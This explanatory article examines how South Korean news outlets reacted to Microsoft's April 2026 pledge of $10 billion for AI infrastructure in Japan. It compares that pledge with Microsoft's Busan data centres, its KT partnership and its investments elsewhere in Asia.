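# South Korean reaction to Microsoft's $10 billion AI pledge to Japan

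## Microsoft in Japan and South Korea before April 2026

On 3 April 2026 Microsoft said it would invest $10 billion in Japan from 2026 through 2029. South Korean media reported the pledge, and some outlets compared South Korea with Japan. ZDNet Korea, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft had no comparable plan for South Korea.

Microsoft had long operated in both countries. Two years earlier, it had pledged a specific dollar amount to Japan over a fixed period. In South Korea, it had built data centres and signed a large deal with KT, one of the country's three big telecom companies. Microsoft's spending in South Korea is much harder to determine, partly because the best-known figure, 2.4 trillion won, also includes KT's spending.

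### Some terms

An investment pledge is a company's public statement that it will spend a certain amount in a country over a stated period. There is usually no binding contract, and companies seldom publish a full breakdown of the spending, so journalists have trouble checking a pledge afterwards.

Much of the money in pledges like Microsoft's goes into data centres, which are buildings full of computers that customers rent over the internet. A provider groups the data centres in one area into a cloud region and sells their computing under one name. Customers choose a region partly for speed, since signals reach a nearby machine sooner, and partly because the choice determines which country their data is stored in. A region's capacity for AI work depends largely on how many GPUs (graphics processing units) its data centres hold. Engineers first designed these chips to draw images, which takes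 a huge number of simple calculations at once. AI needs the same sort of arithmetic, and developers now train and run most AI models on GPUs.

In July 2023, Microsoft was planning to process ChatGPT data entirely within Japan for government and corporate customers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS Secures Generative AI Hub with Expansion of Data Centers in Japan*, which drew on reports by NHK and Kyodo News. This was an early example of data residency, which means storing and processing data inside one country. Only the United States and Europe already had such a service. The likely users were banks and others that have to keep their data in closed systems.

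Data sovereignty, a country's legal and practical control over its data, is broader than data residency. Storing data in the country does not guarantee sovereignty, because an American company may own the servers in Tokyo or Seoul. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities can order such companies to hand over data they control abroad.

### Japan: the $2.9 billion pledge of 2024

Microsoft announced its earlier Japanese pledge in Washington on 9 April 2024, during a state visit by then Japanese Prime Minister Fumio Kishida. The company pledged $2.9 billion over two years, which it called its largest single investment in its 46 years in the country (Microsoft, 2024). The pledge roughly doubled what Microsoft had already committed to AI and cloud infrastructure there.

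The $2.9 billion was for infrastructure, meaning more data-centre capacity and, within it, the latest GPUs. Microsoft announced three other things alongside it, mostly without prices:

- Training in AI skills for 3 million full-time and part-time workers over three years, a year longer than the spending period. The plans included courses for developers, a programme for women, AI teaching in vocational high schools and free material produced with a United Nations training institute.
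- A laboratory in Tokyo, the first in Japan for Microsoft Research Asia, the company's research arm in the region. It would work on robotics, wellbeing and scientific discovery. Here Microsoft did name a sum: $10 million resource grants over five years to both the University of Tokyo and a research partnership between Keio University and Carnegie Mellon University.
- Work with Japan's Cabinet Secretariat on cybersecurity, mainly sharing information, developing talent and supplying security technology.

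Microsoft tied the package closely to Japanese policy. It said the new GPUs would build on its support for GENIAC, an industry ministry programme that helps Japanese companies develop their own AI models, and it linked the security work to the government's updated National Security Strategy. The industry minister, the governor of Tokyo and Kishida all gave approving statements for the press release. This made the pledge a diplomatic event as well as a business decision, which probably helped it get noticed abroad.

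Microsoft gave no number of data centres or GPUs, no sites and no yearly schedule for its pledge, so outsiders can check little beyond the total. The pledge's two-year period ended in April 2026, within days of the new announcement.

### South Korea: the data centres in Busan

Microsoft sells cloud computing in South Korea from two regions, Korea Central in Seoul and Korea South in Busan. In an October 2025 fact sheet, Microsoft (2025) listed its own South Korean data centres only in "the greater Busan area", so the Seoul region presumably runs in space rented from other operators.

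Microsoft completed its first Busan datacenter in 2020. On 23 September 2024 it unveiled a second and larger one, the Miumsandan Datacenter, in an industrial and logistics district in the west of the city. Microsoft's *Celebrating completion of a new datacenter in Busan* credited the city, the industry ministry, the state power company KEPCO and the National Heritage Administration with helping to secure a stable electricity supply. Microsoft designed the building to support cloud services across the Asia-Pacific region. Busan's mayor welcomed it as part of a plan to make his city "a global hub for technology and innovation".

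These facilities, which a mayor calls a global hub, employ about 50 people. Such a small staff is normal for the industry, because a finished data centre needs mostly technicians, guards and maintenance workers. It is a little low for Microsoft, which gives around 50 as the usual staff of a single building in the same fact sheet. Construction takes far more labour, and Microsoft estimates that a typical new project involves 350 construction roles and about 2.2 million hours of work. The company also pays for some local programmes, such as a 55-hour job-training course in Busan for women, young people and people with disabilities.

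Neither the fact sheet nor the announcement of the second data centre includes a construction cost. Microsoft must have spent a good deal in Busan, since it built two data centres there, but it did not present that spending as a national total with start and end dates. A comparison of announced sums would therefore include the $2.9 billion for Japan and nothing for Busan.

### The partnership with KT

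Microsoft's agreement with KT is the obvious candidate for a Korean counterpart to the Japanese pledge. The companies' chief executives, Kim Young-seop and Satya Nadella, attended the signing of a preliminary version at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond on 3 June 2024. Microsoft (2024) described the agreement's aims as joint research, AI and cloud services for the Korean market, an innovation centre and the training of specialists. The companies signed the full five-year agreement on 27 September 2024, four days after the Busan opening, and announced it two days later. It runs until 30 September 2029.

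The firmest figure for Microsoft's spending in South Korea is in KT's *Details on Strategic Partnership with Microsoft* (2024), a filing with the US securities regulator. It lists a $450 million infrastructure supply agreement under which KT and its subsidiary KT Cloud supply networks and data centres. The data-centre part lasts 15 years, and KT warned that the actual amount could change. *KT and Microsoft team up for Korean AI and cloud push* (Wooden, 2024) describes the $450 million as a usage fee that Microsoft pays, so the money enters South Korea as payment for a service. Spread evenly over 15 years, it comes to $30 million a year, far less than the $1.45 billion a year under the 2024 pledge to Japan. The comparison is not a fair one, because the Korean figure leaves out whatever Microsoft spends on its own buildings in Busan.

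The 2.4 trillion won figure does not appear in that filing. When the deal became public, the companies described it only as a "multibillion-dollar" partnership, and Daum's *KT, Microsoft collaborate on AI technology* cited an unnamed source's estimate of several trillion won, including research and staff exchanges. KT gave the precise figure at a press conference on 10 October 2024. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Young-seop "Providing Fast Service While Protecting Sovereignty"*, KT would "jointly invest" 2.4 trillion won (about $1.8 billion at the time) with Microsoft over five years, half of it for research and development. The article does not give each company's share, so the remembered figure is correct as a joint total but not as Microsoft's investment in South Korea.

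The joint press release suggests that KT puts up most of the cash for the partnership, though its wording is thin evidence for that. The release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *KT Corporation and Microsoft take ‘giant step’ to accelerate AI innovation*, describes "an investment from KT" and "a resource commitment from Microsoft" in infrastructure and people. The details fit that wording. Microsoft was to provide engineers, three years of consulting help, credits for its Azure cloud service and support for training more than 19,000 KT employees. KT was to set up a new company, back Korean start-ups and build a cloud business on Microsoft's technology. It also agreed to move its own computer systems onto Azure and intended to give every employee Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, so some of its spending presumably ends up as Microsoft's revenue.

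In January 2025, KT's chief executive projected sales of up to 4.6 trillion won from the partnership over five years, almost twice the joint investment. The Asia Business Daily's *MS Korea Executives Appointed as KT Division Heads* (2025) gave yearly forecasts, which rise from 269 billion won in 2025 to 1.37 trillion won in 2029. These forecasts are for sales, not profits, and most of the money would come in the later years.

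#### What KT and Microsoft have delivered

The two main products both arrived late. KT had planned to finish a Korean version of OpenAI's GPT-4o by the middle of 2025, but launched it on 29 September under the name SOTA K. According to The Asia Business Daily's *KT and MS Launch 'SOTA K', an AI Model Tailored for Korea*, SOTA K did better than the original GPT-4o on Korean civil service and naturalization exams. The three-month delay mattered more than it normally would because OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August.

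The other product, Secure Public Cloud, slipped further. KT had aimed to sell it to public bodies and financial firms in the first quarter of 2025 but launched it that November, starting with companies in finance and manufacturing. It runs on Azure and is KT's main answer to the worry that South Korea was handing control of its technology to an American company. Kim had dismissed that worry at the October 2024 press conference, telling reporters "there is no need to worry too much". According to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Partners with Microsoft to Launch 'Secure Public Cloud'*, the product keeps all data in South Korea. It also encrypts data even during processing, and customers control the encryption keys. If that works as KT describes, a foreign order to hand over stored files should yield only scrambled text to anyone without the customer's key. That gives customers considerable practical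 control, but South Korea still depends on Microsoft for the underlying platform.

Other parts of the deal are also in place. KT opened an innovation centre in its Gwanghwamun building in Seoul in 2025, and Microsoft lists KT among the companies that have given Copilot to all their staff. KT also hired at least two executives from Microsoft Korea to run divisions. It had promised to launch the separate AI consulting company in the first quarter of 2025, but it is unclear whether it ever did so as a subsidiary.

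KT has since changed its chief executive and, to some extent, its approach to Microsoft. Yun (2026), in *Park Yoon-young, CEO of KTCorporation*, reported on a press conference of 6 July 2026 at which the new chief executive, Park Yoon-young, credited the partnership with "clear results", namely new Azure customers, more stable cloud operations and more skilled staff. Yun reported no figure from Park for what either side had spent in total. Park also said KT would avoid relying too heavily on one partner and would work with Google, Palantir and Korean AI start-ups too. Yun linked this change of emphasis to criticism of the Microsoft contract by members of the National Assembly during the legislature's audit. The partnership continues, and in August 2026 KT and Microsoft Korea signed a further agreement with Nonghyup Economic Holdings, which belongs to the country's farm cooperative federation,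 to use AI in retail.

### The AI Tour in Seoul, 26 March 2026

Eight days before announcing its Japan pledge, Microsoft held the Microsoft AI Tour, a promotional event for business customers, at the COEX convention centre in Seoul. Scott Guthrie, the executive in charge of its cloud and AI business, gave the main speech. The company titled its press release "Microsoft Positions Korea as a Global AI Hub", which sounds like an investment announcement.

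Microsoft (2026) announced no investment sum, new data centre or additional GPUs for South Korea, and the release uses the word "hub" only in its headline. Most of the release is about software and the companies that use it. Hyundai Department Store's AI shopping guide, for example, was handling more than 80,000 customer interactions a month, and doctors at Yonsei University Health System had built more than 80 applications of their own. The release also presents KT as a satisfied Copilot user.

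At the event, Cho Won-woo, the head of Microsoft Korea, projected that the Korean AI market would grow from about $7 billion to roughly $50 billion by 2032, according to Financial News in *MS* (2026). This is a forecast of total AI spending in the country, not a pledge by Microsoft to invest.

South Korea looks better on training. Microsoft reported that it and more than 30 partners had helped about 2 million people there learn about AI in 2025. Its 2024 target for Japan, which has more than twice the population, was 3 million people over three years. The comparison is loose, because Microsoft may well count a short online lesson the same way as a full course, and may count differently in the two countries. Still, the figures are evidence against the idea that Microsoft was neglecting South Korea in every area, although the two countries did differ in announced infrastructure investment.

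Microsoft also spoke in Seoul about protecting digital sovereignty and cited its membership in the Trusted Tech Alliance, a group of companies that has agreed on five security and privacy principles. It made no promise there about where it would keep Korean data. The only future date in the release is 1 May 2026, when Microsoft 365 E7, a new business subscription plan, would go on sale.

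## What Microsoft promised Japan on 3 April 2026

Microsoft's $10 billion pledge, worth about 1.6 trillion yen, was its largest financial commitment in Japan, according to Jiji Press' *Microsoft to Invest Record 10 B. Dlrs in Japan* (2026). Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, was in Tokyo for the announcement and presented the plan to Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi.

Microsoft divided the package into technology (data centres and GPUs), trust (mostly cybersecurity) and talent (training). It gave a separate figure for only one item, a $1 million programme of research grants. Some of the other items had begun before April.

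### Technology: data centres and GPUs

Smith told Bloomberg and the Japanese broadcaster TBS in an interview that the biggest outlay would go to new data centres and more cloud capacity (Bloomberg, in The Star, *Microsoft commits US$10bil to Japan AI*, 2026).

The more unusual part of the plan is an arrangement with two Japanese companies, the telecom operator SoftBank Corp. and Sakura Internet. Some news agencies named SoftBank Corp.'s parent, the investment company SoftBank Group, as the partner. Sakura, a much smaller cloud provider from Osaka, is one of the suppliers to Japan's Government Cloud.

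A company that trains an AI model on Azure ordinarily rents GPUs in one of Microsoft's own data centres. Under the new arrangement, the customer would keep using Azure's applications, management tools and other services, but the heavy computing would run on GPUs belonging to SoftBank or Sakura. The customer's model and data would stay in Japan. Microsoft Japan and Sakura described the design in a joint release attached to a stock-exchange notice, さくらインターネット's *当社に関する一部報道について* (2026).

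The two companies meant to serve developers of Japanese-language models, makers of robots and precision machinery, and public bodies with confidential data. These customers often need a Japanese operator for the hardware and have few to choose from.

This goes further than ordinary data residency, because a Japanese company would own the machines as well as house them. It may still fall short of data sovereignty, because the CLOUD Act applies to data that an American company controls, and Microsoft might be able to read or copy what customers keep on its partners' hardware. Microsoft and Sakura wrote in their joint release that the service would secure customers' data sovereignty, but they did not say what access Microsoft would have. Takaichi and SoftBank's chief executive, Junichi Miyakawa, also spoke of sovereignty.

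The arrangement with Sakura was also far from settled. Microsoft wrote that domestic providers "will offer" computing through Azure, but Sakura told its shareholders the same day that the companies had only begun to consider developing such a service together. The English version of the notice, SAKURA internet's *Regarding Certain Media Reports Concerning the Company* (2026), states that "no specific matters have been determined at this time". Sakura's shares still rose 20% that day, while SoftBank's rose 1.6%.

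SoftBank seemed more certain about its part. Miyakawa said customers "will be able to" use its computing platform from within Azure, and the company already had suitable hardware. SoftBank (2025) had described a platform, built on Nvidia's GB200 chips, that it planned to rent to Japanese companies and research institutions. In May 2026, the company announced a GPU cloud service for use within Japan, planned for launch that October (SoftBank, 2026). It is unclear whether Azure customers will reach SoftBank's GPUs through that service or a separate one.

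Microsoft listed two existing products under the same heading. The first, Azure Local, lets customers run Azure software on their own machines, and since February 2026 it has been able to run without a connection to the public cloud. This suits organizations with the strictest rules, though they have to buy and maintain the hardware themselves. The second is the corporate version of GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, which now lets customers keep their code in Japan.

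### Trust: cybersecurity and research

Microsoft named two main government partners for its security work. It will exchange threat intelligence (information about attackers and their methods) with one of them, the National Cybersecurity Office, so that both can spot attacks earlier. Microsoft will also help Japanese organizations adopt AI and secure cloud services, both of which it sells.

The other partner is the National Police Agency. Microsoft's Digital Crime Unit helps police forces find and shut down the servers and other systems behind online crime. In 2025 the unit worked with the Japanese police and the Japan Cybercrime Control Center to break up scam networks operating in India. The April announcement expands that cooperation.

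Microsoft attached no budget, staff numbers or deadlines to any of this, so it will be hard to tell in 2029 whether the company kept its promises. It is also hard to tell how much is new, because the 2024 package included similar promises about sharing information and supplying security technology.

Microsoft also lists the $1 million for research under "trust", for no obvious reason. The money will fund grants for scientists in Japan who want to run large AI analyses and simulations, alongside a fellowship programme for young researchers. Microsoft argues that Japan has exceptional scientific data, in fields such as healthcare and materials, but that many of its researchers lack the computing power to use it. If so, $1 million for the whole country will not help much. In 2024 the company promised ten times as much to each of two recipients. Keio University, which shared in one of those grants,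 began a university-wide partnership with Microsoft in 2026.

### Talent: training a million people

Microsoft aims to train more than one million engineers, developers and workers by 2030. The main part is a programme for one million engineers and developers, which Microsoft will run with the Japanese technology companies Fujitsu, Hitachi, NEC, NTT Data and SoftBank. The courses, some online and some hands-on, teach Microsoft products: Azure, GitHub, two versions of the Copilot assistant and Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building AI applications. The engineers will no doubt learn useful skills, but they will also be more likely to choose Microsoft's tools for their employers and clients, which gives the company a commercial reason to pay for the training.

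A second programme reaches factory and office workers through the Japanese Electrical Electronic and Information Union. Microsoft began it as a pilot in October 2025 and is extending it nationwide to about 580,000 workers. The company promised them "access" to basic AI courses, which is a weaker commitment than training them, since many people with access to an online course never start it. The two programmes together would reach nearly 1.6 million people if everyone took part and no one belonged to both groups.

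Microsoft also has a smaller project in Kyushu, the southern island where much of Japan's chip industry is based. It joined a local consortium that trains semiconductor workers, and will teach AI and cybersecurity to local governments, companies and schools.

In 2024 Microsoft promised to teach AI skills to 3 million people in Japan within three years, and by its own count it had taught 3.4 million after two. The new target of one million engineers is lower but covers more specialized work. In presenting it, Microsoft cited a forecast by Japan's industry ministry that the country will be short of 3.26 million AI and robotics workers by 2040. The company did not say how long a course someone must complete to count as trained, so the total could include anything from people who gained a solid new skill to people who attended only an afternoon's introduction.

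### Smith's meeting with Takaichi

The Prime Minister's Office of Japan (2026) recorded the meeting as a courtesy call. Smith brought Miki Tsusaka, president of Microsoft Japan, and the heads of both partner companies, Miyakawa of SoftBank Corp. and Kunihiro Tanaka of Sakura. Toshiro Ino, a vice minister at the industry ministry, sat on the government's side, according to an AFP photo caption published by Black Belt News Network (2026).

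At the opening, which reporters could watch, Smith told Takaichi, "We are making the biggest investment decision in Japan," according to a Kyodo News report published by Bernama as *MICROSOFT TO MAKE US$10 BLN AI-RELATED INVESTMENT IN JAPAN* (2026). The record is for Microsoft, not for all companies investing in the country. Takaichi's written statement calls the pledge Microsoft's "largest-ever investment in Japan". *Japan Data Center Update 14* (2026), by the consultancy Shulman Advisory, describes it as one of the largest in Japan by a foreign data-centre operator.

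Takaichi said she welcomed the plan partly because her government wants more investment at home to raise long-term growth. She also told Smith that it was "very meaningful" for Japan's data sovereignty, or control over its data. She linked this in her written statement to the use of SoftBank's and Sakura's GPUs, a part of the package that Microsoft and Sakura had only begun to discuss.

Smith gave mostly commercial reasons. He told Bloomberg that Microsoft builds data centres based on "clear demand", and that if it moved too slowly it would lose customers to competitors or hold Japan back. Its main rivals in Japan are Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

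The evidence of demand comes largely from Microsoft. By its count, nearly one in five working-age people in Japan uses generative AI, against about one in six worldwide, and 94% of the companies in the Nikkei 225, Japan's main share index, use its Copilot assistant. The 94% figure is less impressive than it looks, because a company with a few hundred Copilot users among tens of thousands of staff would presumably count. At a strategy briefing on 3 August, Tsusaka said AI adoption in Japan was accelerating even by world standards, according to the Japanese trade site クラウド Watch's *日本マイクロソフトが描く業務プロセス変革と最新セキュリティ戦略* (2026).

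Supply may be a bigger problem than demand. AFP noted that Japan has little spare land and fairly expensive electricity. The country also gets more than 90% of its oil from the Middle East, where a war was entering its second month. When Bloomberg asked Smith about possible oil shortages, he said Microsoft would "manage through it" and pointed to its diverse supply chain, but he did not say where the power for the new data centres would come from.

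### What Microsoft left unstated

Microsoft did not say how much of the $10 billion would go to each of the three headings, or to construction, equipment and training. Smith's remark about the biggest outlay is the only guide, and he gave no percentage. The split matters to Japan because builders and electricians there would earn much of what Microsoft spends on construction, whereas a large part of any spending on GPUs would go abroad to Nvidia and its suppliers. GPUs also go out of date within a few years, while a building can last for decades.

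The company did not name any sites either. Shulman Advisory reported that Microsoft would add AI chips and other equipment at its facilities in eastern and western Japan. This probably means upgrading Azure's two cloud regions in the country, Japan East and Japan West, but it leaves unclear where the new data centres that Smith mentioned will be built. Microsoft also did not give the number of GPUs, the amount of electricity or a yearly schedule.

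It is also unclear whether the partners' spending counts towards the $10 billion. If Microsoft pays SoftBank and Sakura to use their GPUs, it could fairly include those fees. But the partners must first buy the equipment with their own money. On 28 July 2026 Sakura's board approved about 26 billion yen for servers with Nvidia's new Rubin chips and related equipment, according to the Chinese news outlet 界面's *樱花互联网拟投资260亿日元建设生成式AI基础设施，引入英伟达新一代GPU设备* (2026). That is about $160 million at the exchange rate Microsoft used for its pledge, or 1.6% of the $10 billion. Azure customers might one day use those servers, but that would not make the servers a Microsoft investment. The 2.4 trillion won figure for South Korea has a similar problem, although KT said openly that the sum was joint.

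### The yearly rate

The new total is 3.4 times the $2.9 billion that Microsoft pledged in 2024, but it is spread over four years instead of two. The average per year is therefore about 1.7 times as high, at $2.5 billion compared with $1.45 billion.

This assumes that Microsoft spends the money evenly, which it may well not do. Data centres take years to plan and build, and the GPUs go in near the end. For example, if the company spent $1 billion in 2026 and then $2 billion, $3 billion and $4 billion in the following years, its spending would start below the 2024 rate and finish at nearly three times that rate.

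Microsoft did not specify whether "2026" includes the first three months of the year, when the earlier pledge was still running. If the new spending began only in April, the $10 billion covers three and three-quarter years, or about $2.7 billion a year, which is 1.8 times the annual rate of the earlier pledge.

However, the $2.9 billion was for infrastructure alone, while the $10 billion seems to cover all three headings. Reuters' *Microsoft to invest $10b in Japan* (2026), for example, treats training a million engineers as part of the investment. Yearly spending on infrastructure may therefore have risen by less than 1.7 times, though probably not much less, since courses and police cooperation cost little compared with data centres.

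Microsoft's $2.5 billion a year is large by Japanese standards, equal to about a third of the 1.23 trillion yen ($7.7 billion) that the government set aside to support advanced chips and AI in the 2026 fiscal year. But it is only about 0.4% of the roughly $650 billion that the big American cloud companies planned to spend on data centres in 2026, according to Bloomberg.

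## Korean news reports and the missing plan for South Korea

In April 2026 the Financial News and Digital Today covered Microsoft's pledge as news about Japan and drew no lesson for South Korea. ZDNet Korea compared the two countries and said Microsoft had no comparable plan for South Korea, which seems to be right. Microsoft had still invested in South Korea, though, by building data centres without announcing a total for them. These three outlets are too few to show how the Korean press as a whole reacted.

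### The Financial News, 3 and 5 April

The Financial News, a Seoul business daily, had the story online by 1 p.m. on the day of the announcement. In *Microsoft to invest 15 trillion won in Japan*, its Tokyo correspondent, Seo (2026), converted the $10 billion into 15.103 trillion won and drew on the Japanese broadcaster NHK for details of the meeting between Brad Smith and Prime Minister Takaichi. Seo attributed the investment to global competition in AI and the Japanese government's desire for domestic AI with secure data.

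The article is mostly accurate, but Seo, like some news agencies, named SoftBank Group as the partner instead of SoftBank Corp. Seo also wrote that Microsoft "will build" AI infrastructure with Sakura Internet, although that part of the plan was far from settled.

The serious error is in the photo caption, which calls the pledge the largest investment ever made in Japan's data centre sector. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had already promised more. In April 2024 Hiyama and Balmer, in *Japan seeks to reclaim tech edge with overseas help*, reported for AFP that AWS was spending $14 billion to expand its cloud infrastructure in Japan. That is 40% more than Microsoft's $10 billion, which also has to cover training and other items besides data centres. AWS's investment is also larger in yen. At the exchange rate of early 2024, it was worth more than 2 trillion yen, compared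 with 1.6 trillion yen for Microsoft's pledge.

The caption may have come from a narrower claim that lost a word or two in retelling. Jiji Press reported a record for Microsoft, but Bernama's readers could easily take Smith's phrase "the biggest investment decision in Japan" to mean a national record. In Jiji Press' *Microsoft to Invest 10 B. Dlrs in Japan* (2026), a government official's account of Takaichi's reply was more careful, quoting her as welcoming "one of the largest-ever investments in Japan".

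Two days later, The Financial News published a special report, *1,000 Trillion-Won AI Infrastructure Race Heats Up* (2026). It covers the plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft to spend up to $665 billion in 2026, about 70% more than in 2025. Its reporter, Lee Gu-soon, argued that competition in AI now depends less on having the best model than on securing chips, data centres and electricity. Lee did not mention Microsoft's pledge to Japan or any Microsoft plan for South Korea.

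The article reasonably left out the Japanese pledge, which is small compared with the spending it covers. Lee put Microsoft's spending for the year at around $145 billion, and the pledge averages $2.5 billion a year, less than 2% of that. A power project that Microsoft has begun in Texas will cost about $7 billion, according to the same article.

### ZDNet Korea

ZDNet Korea went further than the Financial News, reporting that Microsoft had no comparable plan for South Korea. The article does not appear in Korean or English searches, so it is unclear where ZDNet Korea got this information or whether Microsoft Korea replied.

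The strength of the claim depends on its source, which ZDNet Korea does not give. If Microsoft Korea told a reporter that it had no such plan, that would nearly settle the question. If the reporter looked for a plan and found none, the claim would be weaker, because companies often work on investments for months before announcing them. Microsoft's own public statements are a better test, and they mostly support ZDNet Korea's claim.

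### Digital Today on Japan as a latecomer

In late April the technology news site Digital Today published an article on how Japanese companies were trying to catch up in AI by working with foreign ones. Most of it came from a 24 April report by Cryptopolitan, a site that mainly covers cryptocurrency and blockchain.

The article covers Microsoft's 1.6 trillion yen in one sentence and gives more space to Station Ai, Japan's largest centre for start-ups, which runs a support programme with SoftBank and Nvidia. Five young companies get free use of SoftBank's GPUs, help from Nvidia's engineers and introductions to investors. One of them, Final Aim, makes a generative AI platform. Its chief executive, Masafumi Asakura, planned to use the GPUs to improve the company's technology and reduce the risk of intellectual property disputes.

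Digital Today presented Japan's late start partly as an advantage, because companies that have not invested in older AI can go straight to the newest kind. This is plausible for a small company choosing its first AI tools, but less convincing for Japan as a whole, because a country also needs engineers and computing power, which take years to build up.

The evidence that Japan is behind is a count of AI companies by Tracxn, a market data firm, which found 251 in Japan, 1,500 in Germany, about 5,000 in China and about 30,000 in the United States. The gap is so wide that Japan probably trails, but the exact ratios are unreliable. Such counts depend on what qualifies as an AI company, and an international database may well miss firms that publish only in Japanese. They also leave out most of the AI work at large companies, since Hitachi or NEC would count as one company at most, however many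 AI engineers it employs.

The article also offers a cultural explanation. Sam Giotti, who runs the financial company Habitto, told a fintech conference that Americans put speed first, while the Japanese care more about accuracy. Shin Sakane of Tradom said that Japanese regulators, big companies and start-ups all aim for "100 percent or 120 percent completeness" from the start. Both speakers know Japanese business firsthand, but mistakes are unusually costly in finance, so their experience may not apply to a games studio or a robot maker.

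Digital Today then described two Japanese attempts to catch up:

- SoftBank, NEC, Honda and Sony announced on 12 April that they would set up a joint company to develop a large AI model, with about 100 senior engineers drawn from the four. Each would own 10%. Nippon Steel and three big banks would be minority investors, which leaves it unclear who would own most of the company.
- The industry ministry plans to spend 1 trillion yen over five years on computing, research and training for a Japanese model with 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training.

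The ministry's plan for its main model project comes to 200 billion yen a year. Microsoft's pledge averages 400 billion, twice as much. Microsoft's money goes largely into computing that it will rent out, while the ministry's goes into a model that Japanese companies would control. Digital Today did not make this comparison or mention South Korea. Korean readers could conclude either that Japan was struggling or that it was attracting money that South Korea was not.

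Six months later, on 12 October, ZDNet Korea returned to the subject. *AI 뒤처졌다" 인정한 일본…소버린 AI 투자 규모 세계 2위* (김, 2026) reported that Japan, having admitted that it had fallen behind, was putting large public sums into its own models and computing, with manufacturing and robots as its main strengths. The headline ranks Japan second in the world for investment in "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country develops and runs for itself. In this article, Japan by then looked less like a country waiting for American companies to invest.

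### Whether Microsoft had a plan for South Korea

A comparable plan would be a Microsoft commitment to South Korea with its own announced sum and dates. The partnership with KT comes closest, but its announced total includes KT's spending.

Microsoft's general statements about the region contain no firmer plan for South Korea. In an overview of its Asian data centres in October 2025, Microsoft promised its established markets in Japan and Korea "continued growth and expansion", then gave examples from Japan and Taiwan but none from South Korea. In Japan, it had divided its western cloud region into separate zones so that a failure in one need not interrupt customers' services. In Taiwan, it had opened a new cloud region to some customers and planned to open it to everyone in 2026.

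The lack of a Korean sum in that overview is weak evidence that Microsoft has no plan for South Korea, because the only sum it gives is $3 billion for India. It describes Japan's $2.9 billion only as "a two-year plan". The Seoul AI Tour in March 2026 is better evidence. The Financial News reported that Microsoft promised there to support Korean companies, and an executive with a large investment to announce would probably have mentioned it to the Korean customers in the audience. Still, the lack of an announcement in Seoul does not rule out a plan in preparation, because Microsoft tends to save big announcements for meetings with heads of government, as it did in Tokyo.

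If Microsoft had a plan for South Korea, it had apparently not made it public by December 2026. It had a good opportunity to do so in July, when President Lee Jae Myung visited San Francisco and his government announced $950 billion worth of chip and AI partnerships between Korean and American companies. Nam (2026), in *Samsung, SK, Hyundai expand AI partnerships with Big Tech firms*, reported that SK Group, one of the country's largest conglomerates, expanded its partnership with Microsoft during the visit. This seems to concern memory chips that SK hynix, the group's chip maker, would supply for Microsoft's AI servers. Microsoft sent Rani Borkar, who runs its Azure hardware business, to the president's dinner, which is consistent with a chip deal. Buying Korean chips brings money into South Korea, possibly a lot of it, but does not give the country any data centres.

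ZDNet Korea's claim is therefore correct, but it does not mean that Microsoft was investing nothing in South Korea. By then Microsoft had built two data centres in Busan, one of which it describes as "AI-focused".

### Microsoft's pledges elsewhere in Asia

South Korea's position looks more unusual when compared with the rest of Asia than with Japan alone, since Microsoft has announced sums for several much smaller economies. Microsoft's list of its 2024 announcements includes $2.2 billion for Malaysia and $1.7 billion for Indonesia, as well as the $2.9 billion for Japan.

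On 31 March 2026, three days before the Japanese announcement, Microsoft also promised Thailand more than $1 billion over two years, according to an AFP report carried by Channels TV, *Microsoft To Invest $10bn For Japan AI Data Centres* (2026). Chen, in *Microsoft bets US$6.5 billion on Southeast Asia AI buildout*, described this and a $5.5 billion pledge to Singapore as "back-to-back" investments. In September, Microsoft pledged more than $10 billion by 2030 for data centres and AI in four Gulf states. Edaily's *MS, 2030년까지 중동 AI 인프라에 13.6조 이상 투자* (2026) linked this pledge to the need to keep data and services running during the conflict in the Middle East.

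Microsoft appears to have pledged the most to India. In December 2025 it reportedly added $17.5 billion over four years to the $3 billion listed in the October 2025 overview. The December pledge is about $4.4 billion a year, compared with $2.5 billion a year for Japan.

| Announced | Country | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Japan | $2.9 billion over two years |
| 2024 | Malaysia | $2.2 billion |
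| 2024 | Indonesia | $1.7 billion |
| 2024 | Thailand | "Significant commitments", no sum |
| 2025 | India | $3 billion over two years |
| December 2025 | India | Reportedly $17.5 billion over four years |
| March 2026 | Thailand | More than $1 billion over two years |
| Spring 2026 | Singapore | $5.5 billion |
| April 2026 | Japan | $10 billion, 2026 through 2029 |
| September 2026 | UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait | More than $10 billion by 2030 |

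Adding up these sums would be a mistake because their periods differ and some overlap, and Microsoft does not always include the same things. For example, the Japanese total covers police cooperation and courses for engineers, while Edaily described the Gulf pledge as money for cloud and AI infrastructure.

Changes in the exchange rate can also mislead Korean readers who compare the pledges in won. The Financial News converted Japan's $10 billion into 15.1 trillion won in April, but the won had risen by September, when Edaily converted the same dollar amount into 13.6 trillion. Anyone who remembered only the headlines would think Japan had been promised more than the Gulf states, although the Gulf pledge is at least as large.

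Thailand is probably the most useful comparison for South Korea. Microsoft announced "significant commitments" there in 2024 without giving a figure, then gave one two years later. In April 2026 South Korea was roughly where Thailand had been in 2024, with friendly statements but no total. Unlike Thailand in 2024, South Korea already had two working cloud regions. This may partly explain the missing total, because many of Microsoft's announcements in Southeast Asia accompanied its first data centres in a country. It does not explain why Microsoft made two large pledges to Japan, where it had already been selling cloud computing for years.

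### What a proportionate pledge would be

One way to judge the gap is to ask what South Korea would have received if Microsoft had promised it as much as Japan relative to the size of its economy. Japan's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, was about $4.3 trillion in 2025. South Korea's was about $1.9 trillion. The calculation is:

$10 billion × 1.9 ÷ 4.3 ≈ $4.4 billion

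That would be $1.1 billion a year for four years, or about 6.7 trillion won in total at the April exchange rate, nearly three times the 2.4 trillion won of the KT partnership.

Other ways of comparing the two countries give similar figures. South Korea has about 42% of Japan's population, so a pledge proportional to population would be $4.2 billion. If GDP is adjusted for differences in the cost of living, the Korean economy is about half the size of Japan's, and the figure rises to around $5 billion. Unadjusted GDP is probably the better measure, since GPUs cost about the same in South Korea as in Japan.

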